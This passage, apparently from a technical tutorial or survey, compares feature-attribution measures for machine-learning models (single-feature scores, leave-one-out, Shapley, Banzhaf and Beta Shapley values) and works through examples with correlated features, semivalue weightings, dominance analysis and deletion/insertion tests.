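With exact copies, though, we cannot tell from the data which feature is irrelevant. Suppose there are ten features, with β = 3 in case 2 and γ = 1/3 in case 4. In case 4, the nine other features contribute 9 × 1/3 = 3 times their common value, which is also the value of W. The target is therefore 3W plus noise in both cases, so the two datasets have the same distribution. Any measure that depends only on this distribution must give W the same score in both. The single-feature score is 9 each time, LOCO is 0 and the Shapley value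 is 0.9. Normalised LOCO can be 9 in one case and 0 in the other only because its limit depends on coefficients that the data do not determine. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that W's importance cannot be estimated here, and regard this as a more honest answer than a small Shapley value for every copy. They add that it is a matter of opinion which answer is correct.

The objection is stronger when the correlation is below 1, because the data can then identify the irrelevant feature. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model f = X1 + X2 and an unused third feature, X3, that has correlation ρ with X1. At ρ = 0.8, the Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 34%, 50% and 16% of the variance. With conditional removal, X3 adds value to coalitions without X1, so its 16% share does not violate the dummy axiom. But proportional marginal effects, which are also efficient and weight the orders of arrival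 unequally, give the three features 50%, 50% and 0%.

### Does it improve on leave-one-out?

If d copies of a feature have a total of β² to divide, any efficient and symmetric score, including the Shapley value, must give each copy β²/d. Adding copies can therefore change how features rank. Suppose W explains 9 units of variance and an independent feature U explains 4. With one added copy of W, each of the two copies has a Shapley value of 4.5 and still ranks above U. With a second added copy, the value of each falls to 3, and U ranks first. LOCO ranks U first as soon as W has one duplicate, while the single-feature measure ranks W's copies first however many there are.

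Du and colleagues argue that LOCO and the Shapley value share a flaw, since both underestimate features that depend on other predictors. Owen and Prieur consider it reasonable to divide importance equally between such features. In their example, f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2 and x1 is always a million times x2. The first feature has a far larger coefficient and variance, yet both features get the same Shapley value. They defend this result by noting that f can be written as a function of either feature alone.

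Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the Shapley value adds little to LOCO, because it does not remove the effect of correlation and its size is harder to interpret directly than a LOCO score. In their four simulations, normalised LOCO usually did better. But they wanted a score that correlation does not distort, and someone who wants to divide the explained variance among the features would judge the results differently.

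Covert and colleagues disagree and call the Shapley value "the most complete explanation" among the summaries they compare, mainly because it divides all of the full set's value among the features and accounts for interactions, whereas removing one feature at a time can give near-zero scores to an entire group of correlated features. They acknowledge that how much such shortcomings matter depends on the application.

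Their argument is convincing for redundant groups such as A and B, which together receive 14/3 of the total of 7. But the Shapley value fully describes only how the total is divided. A and C have the same score, and only their full sequences of average contributions at each coalition size distinguish them. An analyst who estimates Shapley values by sampling coalitions of each size can report these averages without running the model again.

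## Correlated features in a linear model, worked out exactly

A linear model has no interactions of its own, but conditional removal creates them in the value function when features are correlated. With two features, we can work out exactly how this affects each measure.

### Two features

Take the model f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If we know only x1, the expected value of x2 is ρ·x1, and the same holds the other way round. With conditional removal, the value function for one prediction is:

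| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| x1 | β1·x1 + β2·ρ·x1 |
| x2 | β2·x2 + β1·ρ·x2 |
| Both | β1·x1 + β2·x2 |

Subtracting these values gives the scores of feature 1:

| Measure | Score of feature 1 |
|---|---|
| Single-feature | x1·(β1 + ρ·β2) |
| Leave-one-out | β1·(x1 − ρ·x2) |
| Shapley value | β1·x1 + ρ·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)/2 |

Swapping the subscripts gives the scores of feature 2.

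When x1 joins the empty coalition, it adds its own term, β1·x1, and also improves the estimate of x2, which adds ρ·β2·x1. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) calls these the direct and indirect effects. When x1 joins a coalition that already contains x2, the indirect effect is zero because no absent feature is left to estimate. The direct effect becomes β1·(x1 − ρ·x2), because x1 was already estimated as ρ·x2.

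Suppose β1 = 1.5, β2 = 1 and ρ = 0.6. At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 2.5 and the scores are:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 1.35 | 1.15 | 2.5 |

The single-feature scores add up to 1.5 more than the prediction, and the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.5 less. This 1.5 is the size of the pairwise interaction in v, which equals −ρ·(β1·x2 + β2·x1).

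The interaction depends on the input as well as the correlation. At (1, −1), the prediction is 0.5 and the interaction is +0.3. Feature 1 scores 2.1 alone and 2.4 when it joins feature 2, because the expected value of x1 given a negative x2 is negative. The two features are redundant at (1, 1) and complementary at (1, −1), although the model and the correlation are the same.

### A feature the model ignores

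If β1 = 0, the model never uses x1. Its single-feature score is still ρ·β2·x1, its Shapley value is half of that, and its leave-one-out score is zero. With β2 = 1, ρ = 0.6 and the input (1, 1), the scores are:

| Measure | x1 (unused) | x2 (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 0.6 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The Shapley values must add up to the prediction, so the 0.3 assigned to x1 lowers the score of x2 by the same amount. As ρ approaches 1, both scores approach 0.5. The leave-one-out score of an unused feature is zero in any model, linear or not, because the feature cannot change the expected output once all the others are known.

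Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat credit for an unused feature as a fault. They propose defining the dummy axiom in terms of the model f instead of the value function v, so that a feature that never changes f must score zero. They fitted a lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients. The lasso used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero scores. They warn that such scores in a fairness audit could lead people to believe that a model is sensitive to an attribute it does not use.

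Some credit of this kind can come from poor estimation. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if an analyst estimates conditional expectations from rows that match the input exactly, and each of the input's values is unique in the data, the only matching row is the input itself. Any single feature then appears to determine the whole prediction. In the example above, x1 and x2 would each get a Shapley value of 0.5, even if they were independent. Averaging over similar rows reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

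Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, objects to Shapley credit even when it is computed exactly. If x1 causes x2 and the cause always joins the coalition first, x1 receives its single-feature score and x2 its leave-one-out score. If x2 causes x1, the roles reverse. The conditional Shapley value is the average of these two cases, so in Rozenfeld's view, using it means inferring causation from correlation in both directions at once.

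Heskes and colleagues think the right credit depends on how the features influence each other in the real world. In one of their examples, x1 is the season, x2 is the temperature, and a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Season affects temperature, so they consider it reasonable to give season half or all of ρ·β2·x1. But if a third factor causes both features, changing x1 would not change x2, so x1 should get nothing. Conditional Shapley values are the same in both situations. They match the causal answer when the two features influence each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may.

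Giving season no credit also has a drawback. Heskes and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional Shapley values gave similar explanations for both predictions, mainly crediting temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values, which also counted the effect of season on temperature, gave different explanations for the two days.

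Other researchers consider the credit useful because it reveals information in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes it as an advantage for studying indirect influence, where a feature affects predictions through its correlates. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests this idea on gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, which tends to give nonzero weights to only a few genes in each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because a gene with zero weight could still score highly. The paper adds that an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, can share the credit among them without conditional removal.

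The same paper describes a case where the credit is unhelpful. A logistic regression predicted whether loan applicants would default, and the researchers replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values. Predicted risk fell much further when they used interventional rankings. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly its interventional score. Still, it illustrates why credit assigned to an unused feature doesn't help an applicant who wants a different decision.

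### Interventional removal makes the measures equal

With interventional removal, each absent feature contributes its coefficient times its overall mean, regardless of the present features. If μ_i is the mean of feature i, adding that feature to any coalition replaces β_i·μ_i with β_i·x_i. Every marginal contribution is therefore

β_i·(x_i − μ_i),

and so is every Δ_k(i). The single-feature score, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value coincide. In the example with β = (1.5, 1), all three are 1.5 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, whatever the correlation, and an unused feature scores zero on each. This derivation does not require a normal distribution.

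In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) prove the same formula for conditional removal when the features are independent. They consider it potentially very wrong for dependent features, even in a linear model, because they define the true Shapley value by conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from experiments with linear models, where conditional Shapley values had larger errors than interventional ones. But they measured error as the distance from β_i·(x_i − μ_i), which is the interventional score itself. Neither comparison can show which definition is better, because each group assumed one of the definitions from the start.

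For a single prediction of a linear model, a feature's score depends on coalition size only because of how the analyst removes features. Any difference between the single-feature and leave-one-out scores reflects relationships among the inputs, since the model's response to each feature is constant.

This does not extend to every global value function. Suppose v(S) is the variance of the interventional outputs across the dataset. Feature 1 contributes β1² when added to the empty coalition but β1² + 2ρ·β1·β2 when added to feature 2, because the variance of a sum includes the covariance. In the example, these are 2.25 and 4.05. The sequences for individual predictions are flat, but the variance across predictions depends on the correlation.

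### More than two features

Kwon and Zou extend the conditional calculation to d features. They again assume a linear model and normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of features now has the same correlation ρ, which is at least 0 and below 1. Let

r_k = ρ / (1 + ρ·(k−1)).

If k features are known, the best guess for any absent feature is r_k times the sum of their values. The weight r_k falls as k grows because the information in the known features increasingly overlaps. For ρ = 0.5, r_k is 1/2 with one known feature, 1/3 with two and 1/11 with ten.

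In this notation, Δ_k(i) is the sum of four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β_i·x_i | The feature's own term in the model |
| + r_{k+1} · (d−1−k)/(d−1) · x_i · B | What x_i adds to the guesses for absent features |
| − r_k · k/(d−1) · β_i · X | The part of the feature's own term that the coalition had already guessed |
| − (r_k − r_{k+1}) · k(d−1−k)/((d−1)(d−2)) · C | The reduced weight of the earlier members in the guesses for absent features |

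Here B is the sum of the other features' coefficients and X is the sum of their values. C is the sum of x_l·β_m over all ordered pairs of different features l and m, neither of which is i. The fractions come from averaging over coalitions, where another feature is absent with probability (d−1−k)/(d−1) and present with probability k/(d−1). The fraction in the last term is the probability that l is present and m is absent. With two features there are no pairs l and m, so the last term is zero and the formula gives the scores derived above.

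If the model ignores feature i, β_i is zero, so the first and third terms vanish. The remaining two terms are the credit the feature gets through correlation. Both contain the factor d−1−k, the number of other features still absent, so this credit is zero at the largest coalition size. The second term also shrinks as k grows because r_{k+1} falls.

For example, take eleven features with ρ = 0.5. Ten have a coefficient of 0.1, the model ignores the eleventh, and every feature has the value 1, so the prediction is 1. The formula gives:

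| Coalition size k | Unused feature | Each used feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single-feature) | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| 10 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0.009 |
| Shapley value | 0.073 | 0.093 |

Most of the credit that the unused feature gets through correlation disappears once one or two other features are known. The used features' scores also fall steeply, because much of their single-feature credit comes from their correlation with one another. The unused feature's Shapley value is still 78% of a used feature's, and the empty coalition contributes 63% of the unused feature's value. The leave-one-out measure completely separates unused from used features, but their scores are 0 and 0.009, a difference that estimation errors could easily hide.

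The decline is not always this smooth. If x_i is lower than expected from the known features, learning it can lower the guesses for absent features with positive coefficients. The borrowed credit can then be negative at some sizes, even if x_i is positive.

Kwon and Zou's main theorem allows the features to form separate groups, with one correlation within each group and none between groups. Only members of feature i's own group then affect its score. To find Δ_k(i), one applies the formula within that group and averages over the number of its members in the coalition. The result is a weighted sum of products of feature values and coefficients. The weights depend on the correlations and k but not on the input, so one can calculate them once and reuse them for every input.

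Group size determines how quickly borrowed credit fades. Suppose an unused feature correlates with only one other feature, whose coefficient is β2. It contributes ρ·β2·x1 when that partner is absent and nothing when it is present, so

Δ_k(1) = ρ·β2·x1 · (d−1−k)/(d−1).

The unused feature's contribution falls linearly as the coalition grows, and its Shapley value is half its single-feature score, however many other features there are. When the coalition contains half of the other features, the contribution is still 50% of the single-feature score, compared with only 2.4% in the example with eleven equally correlated features.

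## Other weightings of the sizes, and when the ranking does not depend on them

An analyst who only wants to rank features does not need the scores to add up, so they can weight the coalition sizes unequally. In the three-feature example, the weights determine whether A ranks above or below C, but A and B tie under any weights.

### What remains without efficiency

A semivalue scores feature i by

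w_0·Δ_0(i) + w_1·Δ_1(i) + … + w_{d−1}·Δ_{d−1}(i),

with non-negative weights that add up to one. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, prove that these averages are the only scores that meet four requirements. The scores must be linear in v and must treat all features symmetrically. If adding features never lowers v, no score may be negative. And if every feature adds a fixed amount to any coalition, its score must be that amount. Together, these requirements imply the dummy axiom. Dubey and colleagues wanted to describe a player's prospects in a game, and they consider efficiency a natural requirement only for dividing a total fairly.

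As in the proof for the Shapley value, we only need to consider simple games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a given group of features and 0 otherwise. The group's members again all get the same score, but without efficiency that score can be any number, as long as it depends only on the group's size. Since there are d possible group sizes, d numbers determine the scoring rule. The averages Δ_0 to Δ_{d−1} are d independent rules of this kind, so every other rule is a weighted sum of them.

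No weight can be negative. In a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than k members and 0 otherwise, a feature contributes 1 at size k and nothing at any other size, so its score is w_k. The weights must also add up to one, because a feature that always adds 1 has a score equal to their sum, and that score has to be 1.

The single-feature and leave-one-out measures are the two extreme semivalues, with all the weight on the smallest or the largest size.

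### Features that are present with probability t

Coalition size can also vary continuously. Suppose that each feature other than i is present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected contribution of i is then

g_i(t) = Σ C(d−1, k) · t^k · (1−t)^{d−1−k} · Δ_k(i),

where the sum runs over k from 0 to d−1. In the three-feature example, this gives 4(1−t)² + 6t(1−t) for A. The formula is easy to check directly. A adds nothing if B is present. If B is absent, A adds 4, plus the bonus of 2 if C is present, so its expected contribution is (1−t)(4 + 2t), which is the same expression. For C the result is 1 + 4t − 2t².

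| Probability t | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single-feature) | 4 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3.375 | 1.875 |
| 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 1.375 | 2.875 |
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 3 |
| Average over all t (Shapley) | 7/3 | 7/3 |

At t = 0 no other feature is present, and at t = 1 all of them are. At t = 1/2 every coalition is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power. The average over all t is the Shapley value. To see why, we can let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. If i arrives at time t, each other feature is already present with probability t. The arrival times also put the features in a random order, and a feature's expected credit in a random order is its Shapley value.

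These curves come from the multilinear extension of v, which gives each feature its own probability of being present and takes the expected value of the resulting random coalition. The derivative with respect to feature i's probability is i's expected contribution. Guillermo Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, obtained the Banzhaf value as this derivative with every probability set to 1/2. (He is a game theorist, not the statistician Owen whose work on Sobol indices appears above.)

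Other values of t give the weighted Banzhaf values, whose weights are w_k = C(d−1, k)·t^k·(1−t)^{d−1−k}. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, instead average over t with a density proportional to t^{β−1}(1−t)^{α−1}, for two positive numbers α and β. With B for the beta function, the weights are

w_k = C(d−1, k) · B(k+β, d−1−k+α) / B(α, β).

Setting both numbers to 1 gives the Shapley value. With β = 1, raising α moves weight towards small coalitions, while with α = 1, raising β moves the scores towards leave-one-out. For five features, the weights are:

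| Measure | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 50.0% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 1/4 | 31.6% | 42.2% | 21.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Shapley | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Banzhaf | 6.3% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 3/4 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 21.1% | 42.2% | 31.6% |
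| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 4 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Banzhaf weights concentrate more around the middle sizes as the number of features grows. With 101 features, sizes 40 to 60 have 96% of the Banzhaf weight but only 21% of the Shapley weight. A Banzhaf score for a model with many inputs therefore measures what a feature adds when about half the others are present, and is barely affected by what it adds when almost none or almost all of them are present.

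For a fixed number of features, a semivalue can give the sizes any non-negative weights that add up to one, even putting all the weight on one middle size. Dubey and colleagues also consider rules that work for any number of features, where adding a feature that never changes v leaves the other scores unchanged. They prove that every such rule averages g_i(t) over some probability distribution of t. With three features, the middle size has weight 2t(1−t) for a given t, so no such rule can give it more than half the weight.

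### What the Banzhaf value gains and loses

The dividend of a group containing i and m other features counts towards i's contribution only if all m are present, which has probability t^m. Its weight is therefore 1/2^m in the Banzhaf value and 1/(m+1) in the Shapley value. For a group of six features, these weights are 1/32 and 1/6, so the Banzhaf value gives little weight to interactions among many features.

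The same weights explain why Banzhaf scores don't add up to the full total. Each member of a group of three gets a quarter of the group's dividend, so together they get only three quarters. In the example, the scores sum to 7.5 instead of 7 because they include only −1.5 of the −2 that belongs to the group A, B and C.

In exchange, the Banzhaf value has a property that the Shapley value lacks, which Covert and colleagues call 2-efficiency. If an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's score equals the sum of their separate scores. When A and B are merged, the new feature adds 4 alone and 6 when added to C. Its Banzhaf value is 5, the same as 2.5 + 2.5. Its Shapley value is also 5, but the separate Shapley values add up to only 14/3. This difference could matter when one survey answer occupies two columns of a spreadsheet. Merging can still change the Banzhaf values of other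 features, and here C's falls from 2.5 to 2.

RISE, a technique for explaining image classifiers, uses a closely related score. It hides each part of the image with probability 1/2 and scores a part by the average output when that part is visible. Covert and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value also subtracts the average output when the part is hidden. This cannot change the ranking, because the overall average is midway between the two averages for any part, which makes the Banzhaf value twice the difference between the RISE score and the overall average. In the example, the average over all eight coalitions is 4.25 and the average over the four that contain A is 5.5, so A's Banzhaf value is 2 × (5.5 − 4.25) = 2.5.

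### Why data valuation uses unequal weights

Kwon and Zou designed Beta Shapley for data valuation, in which training examples take the place of features and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in S. They argue that an example's average contribution usually shrinks as the training set grows, while sampling noise grows relative to it. In one test, they flipped the labels of 10% of 200 training examples and compared average contributions to accuracy. Correctly labelled examples contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones to small training sets. Above about 150 examples, the confidence bands for the two groups overlapped on all four datasets.

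This is good evidence for giving small sizes more weight when valuing data. It does not carry over directly to features. The 150th training example usually resembles many earlier ones, but the last column of a table may contain information that no other column has, or complete an interaction such as an exclusive-or. (Kwon and Zou's later WeightedSHAP learns the weights from data.)

Researchers have also used the Banzhaf value for this purpose. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as more robust when v is random, for example when training the same model twice gives two different accuracies.

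### Fitting an additive model to the coalitions

Semivalues also arise from regression. LIME, a widely used explanation method, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. In its basic form, the simple model predicts v(S) as a constant b_0 plus a number b_i for each feature present in S. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the coalition. Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty LIME normally adds to keep the explanation short, suitable weights make the coefficients b_i equal to each of the main measures:

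| Measure | Weight of a coalition with s features |
|---|---|
| Single-feature | 1 if s is 0 or 1, otherwise 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if s is d−1 or d, otherwise 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 for every coalition |
| Shapley | (d−1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d−s)] |

The Shapley weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fitted model has to match both exactly. That is efficiency in another form. Fitting the three-feature example in each of these ways gives:

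| Measure | Constant | A | B | C | Prediction for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Shapley | 0 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The true values are 0 for no features and 7 for all three. The single-feature fit is exact for coalitions of at most one feature. For larger ones, its predictions are too high when A and B are both present, and too low when C is present with only one of them. The leave-one-out fit is exact for coalitions of at least two features but predicts 4 for the empty coalition. The Banzhaf fit has the smallest total squared error over all eight coalitions, but it is wrong for the empty and full coalitions. No additive model can match every coalition, because v contains interactions, and the weights determine how the errors are spread across coalitions.

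Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related result for semivalues in general in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. Apart from the two extremes, a semivalue equals the coefficients of an additive fit to v on the coalitions between empty and full, plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The constant does not affect the order, so ranking features by such a semivalue is the same as ranking them by their coefficients in the additive fit.

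The constant does matter for estimating the scores. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain that regression methods for general semivalues typically have to estimate the sum of the scores, which adds error. For Shapley values, efficiency gives that sum from two values of v. Their method fits a model such as boosted trees to v on a sample of coalitions, computes the fitted model's semivalue exactly, then corrects it using the fitted model's errors. In tests on eight datasets, its error for semivalues other than Shapley was up to 390 times lower than the best earlier estimator's.

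An analyst can use the same sampled values of v to estimate and compare any semivalues. Witter and colleagues describe an estimator that uses every sampled value for every feature, and only the multipliers in its formula depend on the weights. However, estimates for sizes with few sampled coalitions will be noisy.

### When the weights cannot change the order

The difference between the scores of two features i and j is

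Σ w_k · [Δ_k(i) − Δ_k(j)].

A and C have average contributions of 4, 3, 0 and 1, 3, 3 at coalition sizes 0, 1 and 2, so A's score minus C's is 3(w_0 − w_2). The weight on the middle size does not affect their order. A ranks higher if size 0 has more weight than size 2, C ranks higher if size 2 has more, and they tie if these two weights are equal, as they are under any symmetric weighting, including Shapley and Banzhaf.

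Every semivalue ranks i at least as high as j exactly when Δ_k(i) ≥ Δ_k(j) at every size k. If this condition holds, every term in the weighted sum of the differences Δ_k(i) − Δ_k(j) is zero or positive, whatever the weights. If i's average contribution is lower than j's at some size, the semivalue that puts all its weight on that size ranks i below j.

Freixas (2009), in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*, proves that i ranks strictly above j under every semivalue with positive weight on every size exactly when i's average is at least as high as j's at every size and higher at one or more. If the order of i and j changes with size, these semivalues can still disagree, because one can put 99.9% of its weight on the size where i is behind and spread the rest over the others.

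This criterion is stricter than most users need. The usual semivalues are all averages over t, so it is enough that g_i(t) ≥ g_j(t) for every t. Freixas gives an example with ten voters, in which a coalition either wins or loses. Adding a voter of the first type turns 1 of the 36 possible coalitions of size 2 from losing to winning, while adding a voter of the second type turns none. At size 3, the first type turns 7 of 84 coalitions and the second turns 10. The first type is ahead at sizes 4 to 6, and neither type contributes anything at any other size. Neither type leads at every size, but the first has the higher expected contribution for every t strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore ranks higher under the Shapley value and all Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values, and only a rule that concentrates on size 3 reverses the order.

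Agreement between two popular measures is much weaker evidence. In another of Freixas's voting games, with eight voters, the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank all the voters in the same order, but the weighted Banzhaf value with t = 1/4 reverses the order of the first and fourth voters.

With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values always rank the features the same way. Let m be the third feature, and write a for v(i) − v(j) and b for v(i with m) − v(j with m). The gap between i's and j's average contributions is a at size 0, (a+b)/2 at size 1 and b at size 2. Any semivalue with w_0 = w_2, including these two, therefore puts i ahead of j by (a+b)/2.

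This no longer holds with four features. Suppose one feature contributes 6 more than another at sizes 0 and 3 but 4 less at sizes 1 and 2. Its Shapley value is then higher by 1, but its Banzhaf value is lower by 1.5. *Some surprising properties of power indices* (Saari and Sieberg, 2001) proves that, for some game with 15 players, different indices, which are formulas for measuring a player's power, produce more than a trillion different rankings. Fifteen players can be ordered in only about 1.3 trillion ways, so most of the possible orders in this game are the ranking given by some index. This is a worst case, so we can't infer from it how often reasonable weights disagree on real data.

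### Dominance analysis

Statisticians use the all-sizes criterion in regression. Budescu's *Dominance Analysis* (1993) introduced a method for comparing predictors across all possible submodels, which Azen and Budescu extended in 2003. The current form distinguishes three levels of dominance, which dominance-analysis' *Dominance Levels* defines by how much each predictor adds to R²:

| Level | Predictor i dominates j if |
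|---|---|
| Complete | i adds more than j to every submodel that contains neither |
| Conditional | i adds more than j on average at every submodel size |
| General | i adds more than j on average over all sizes |

General dominance compares features by their Shapley values. If one feature conditionally dominates another, their order does not depend on how the coalition sizes are weighted. Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance.

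The documentation of *dominanceanalysis*, a package for the statistical language R, works through a survey of clerical employees at a large financial organisation. Six survey items predict an overall rating. Their average contributions to R² are:

| Item | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.374 | 0.287 | 0.220 | 0.169 | 0.371 |
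| Learning | 0.389 | 0.227 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.156 |
| Raises | 0.348 | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.120 |
| Privileges | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| Advance | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| Critical | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Complaints ranks first and learning second at every coalition size, so no choice of weights can change the top two. Of the 15 pairs of items, 11 keep the same order whatever the weights.

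Privileges and advance form one of the other four pairs. Privileges contributes far more alone, but advance contributes more from size 2 onwards. Advance adds only 0.024 by itself, but 0.102 to a model that already contains learning and raises. The Shapley value ranks privileges higher, at 0.051 against 0.028. The Banzhaf weights reverse the order, giving privileges 0.031 and advance 0.033, because they put less weight on the empty coalition, where privileges is far ahead.

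Raises scores higher than privileges at every coalition size except the largest, where it scores 0.001 lower. Conditional dominance therefore fails for this pair too, but privileges ranks higher only under a semivalue that puts almost all its weight on the leave-one-out score. This is why the size of each reversal is more useful to know than whether dominance holds.

An order that is the same at every size may still change in a new sample. The documentation repeats the analysis on 100 random resamples of the data. Complaints conditionally dominated learning in 89 of them, but learning conditionally dominated raises in only 48. Learning had a higher Shapley value than raises in 68. These percentages are rough, since the documentation recommends at least 1,000 resamples.

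A feature that conditionally dominates another can still contribute less to some coalitions of a given size. In the same documentation, five tests of specific skills predict general intelligence, and the reading test has a higher average contribution than the picture test at every size. But if the model already contains the vocabulary test, adding the picture test raises R² by 0.125 and adding the reading test raises it by 0.077. Reweighting the sizes cannot reveal this, because every semivalue averages over the coalitions within each size.

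### Taking the largest contribution

Catav and colleagues proposed in 2021 to score a feature by its largest marginal contribution to any coalition. They wanted a measure for explaining data that would not lower a feature's importance because the dataset also contains a close copy. Averages over coalition sizes generally do not guarantee this. In the earlier example of a feature that explains 9 units of variance, every added copy lowers the feature's Shapley value, but its largest contribution stays at 9 because it still adds 9 to the empty coalition.

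In the three-feature example, A and B each contribute at most 6, when added to C, and C contributes at most 3. In the earlier example with four columns of bits, x1, x2 and x2's copy x3 each score one bit, and the unrelated x4 scores zero. The measure therefore gives a positive score to every column that is useful in some combination.

Finding a feature's largest contribution can take a lot of computation. With 20 features, each feature can join 524,288 coalitions, and a random sample may miss the one where its contribution is largest. Known structure in v can shorten the search. Under diminishing returns, the largest contribution is the single-feature score, and under increasing returns it is the leave-one-out score.

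Taking a maximum also exaggerates noise. Suppose a useless feature's true contributions are all zero, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average of 1,000 estimates will be close to zero, but the largest will typically be about 0.03. A weakly useful feature could easily have an average below 0.03, so the threshold for calling a feature relevant by its maximum has to rise with the number of coalitions searched.

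## Which coalition sizes rank features best

Changing the weights on coalition sizes can change which feature ranks first, so an analyst needs a way to tell which ranking is better. Because nobody knows the true importance of the features in a real model, researchers test a ranking by adding or removing features in ranked order and recording how quickly the output changes.

### Adding and removing features in order

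*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) studies two tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018 to compare explanations of image classifiers. The deletion test replaces pixels with a plain colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and a good ranking makes the classifier's confidence fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes confidence rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels replaced or restored. In one example, a classifier recognises an albatross and the deletion area is 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of the pixels must be replaced before the classifier completely stops recognising the bird.

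Both tests are easy to run by hand on the three-feature example, where A and B are duplicates and C adds a bonus when combined with either. The table shows the sum of the values after each step. A good ranking produces a high sum when features are added and a low sum when they are removed.

| Order, highest first | Sum while adding | Sum while removing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 | 7 + 1 + 0 = 8 |
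| A, C, B | 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 | 7 + 4 + 0 = 11 |
| C, A, B | 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |

Swapping A and B gives the other three orders, with the same sums. The order that does best when features are added does worst when they are removed. In the adding test, C should come second, because B contributes nothing once A is present. In the removing test, the output stays high until both duplicates are gone, so removing C between them delays the fall. More generally, Kwon and Zou think that no single attribution method does well on both kinds of test.

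The single-feature measure ranks C last and leave-one-out ranks it first, so both score 15 when adding features. No weighting of the coalition sizes can place C strictly between A and B, because A and B tie at every size.

The two tests also emphasise different coalition sizes. Let g_1 be the gain from the first feature added, g_2 the gain from the second, and so on. The sum while adding is then

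d·v(none) + d·g_1 + (d−1)·g_2 + … + 1·g_d,

because every later coalition keeps the earlier gains. The first gain is the top feature's single-feature score, and it counts d times. In the removal test, the first loss is the top feature's leave-one-out score, and that also counts d times. Insertion therefore favours contributions to small coalitions and deletion favours contributions to large ones, at least at the top of the ranking. After the first step, the link with the average contributions weakens. The coalition now consists of the highest-ranked features instead of a random selection, and a feature that does well alone may add nothing to the ones ahead of it.

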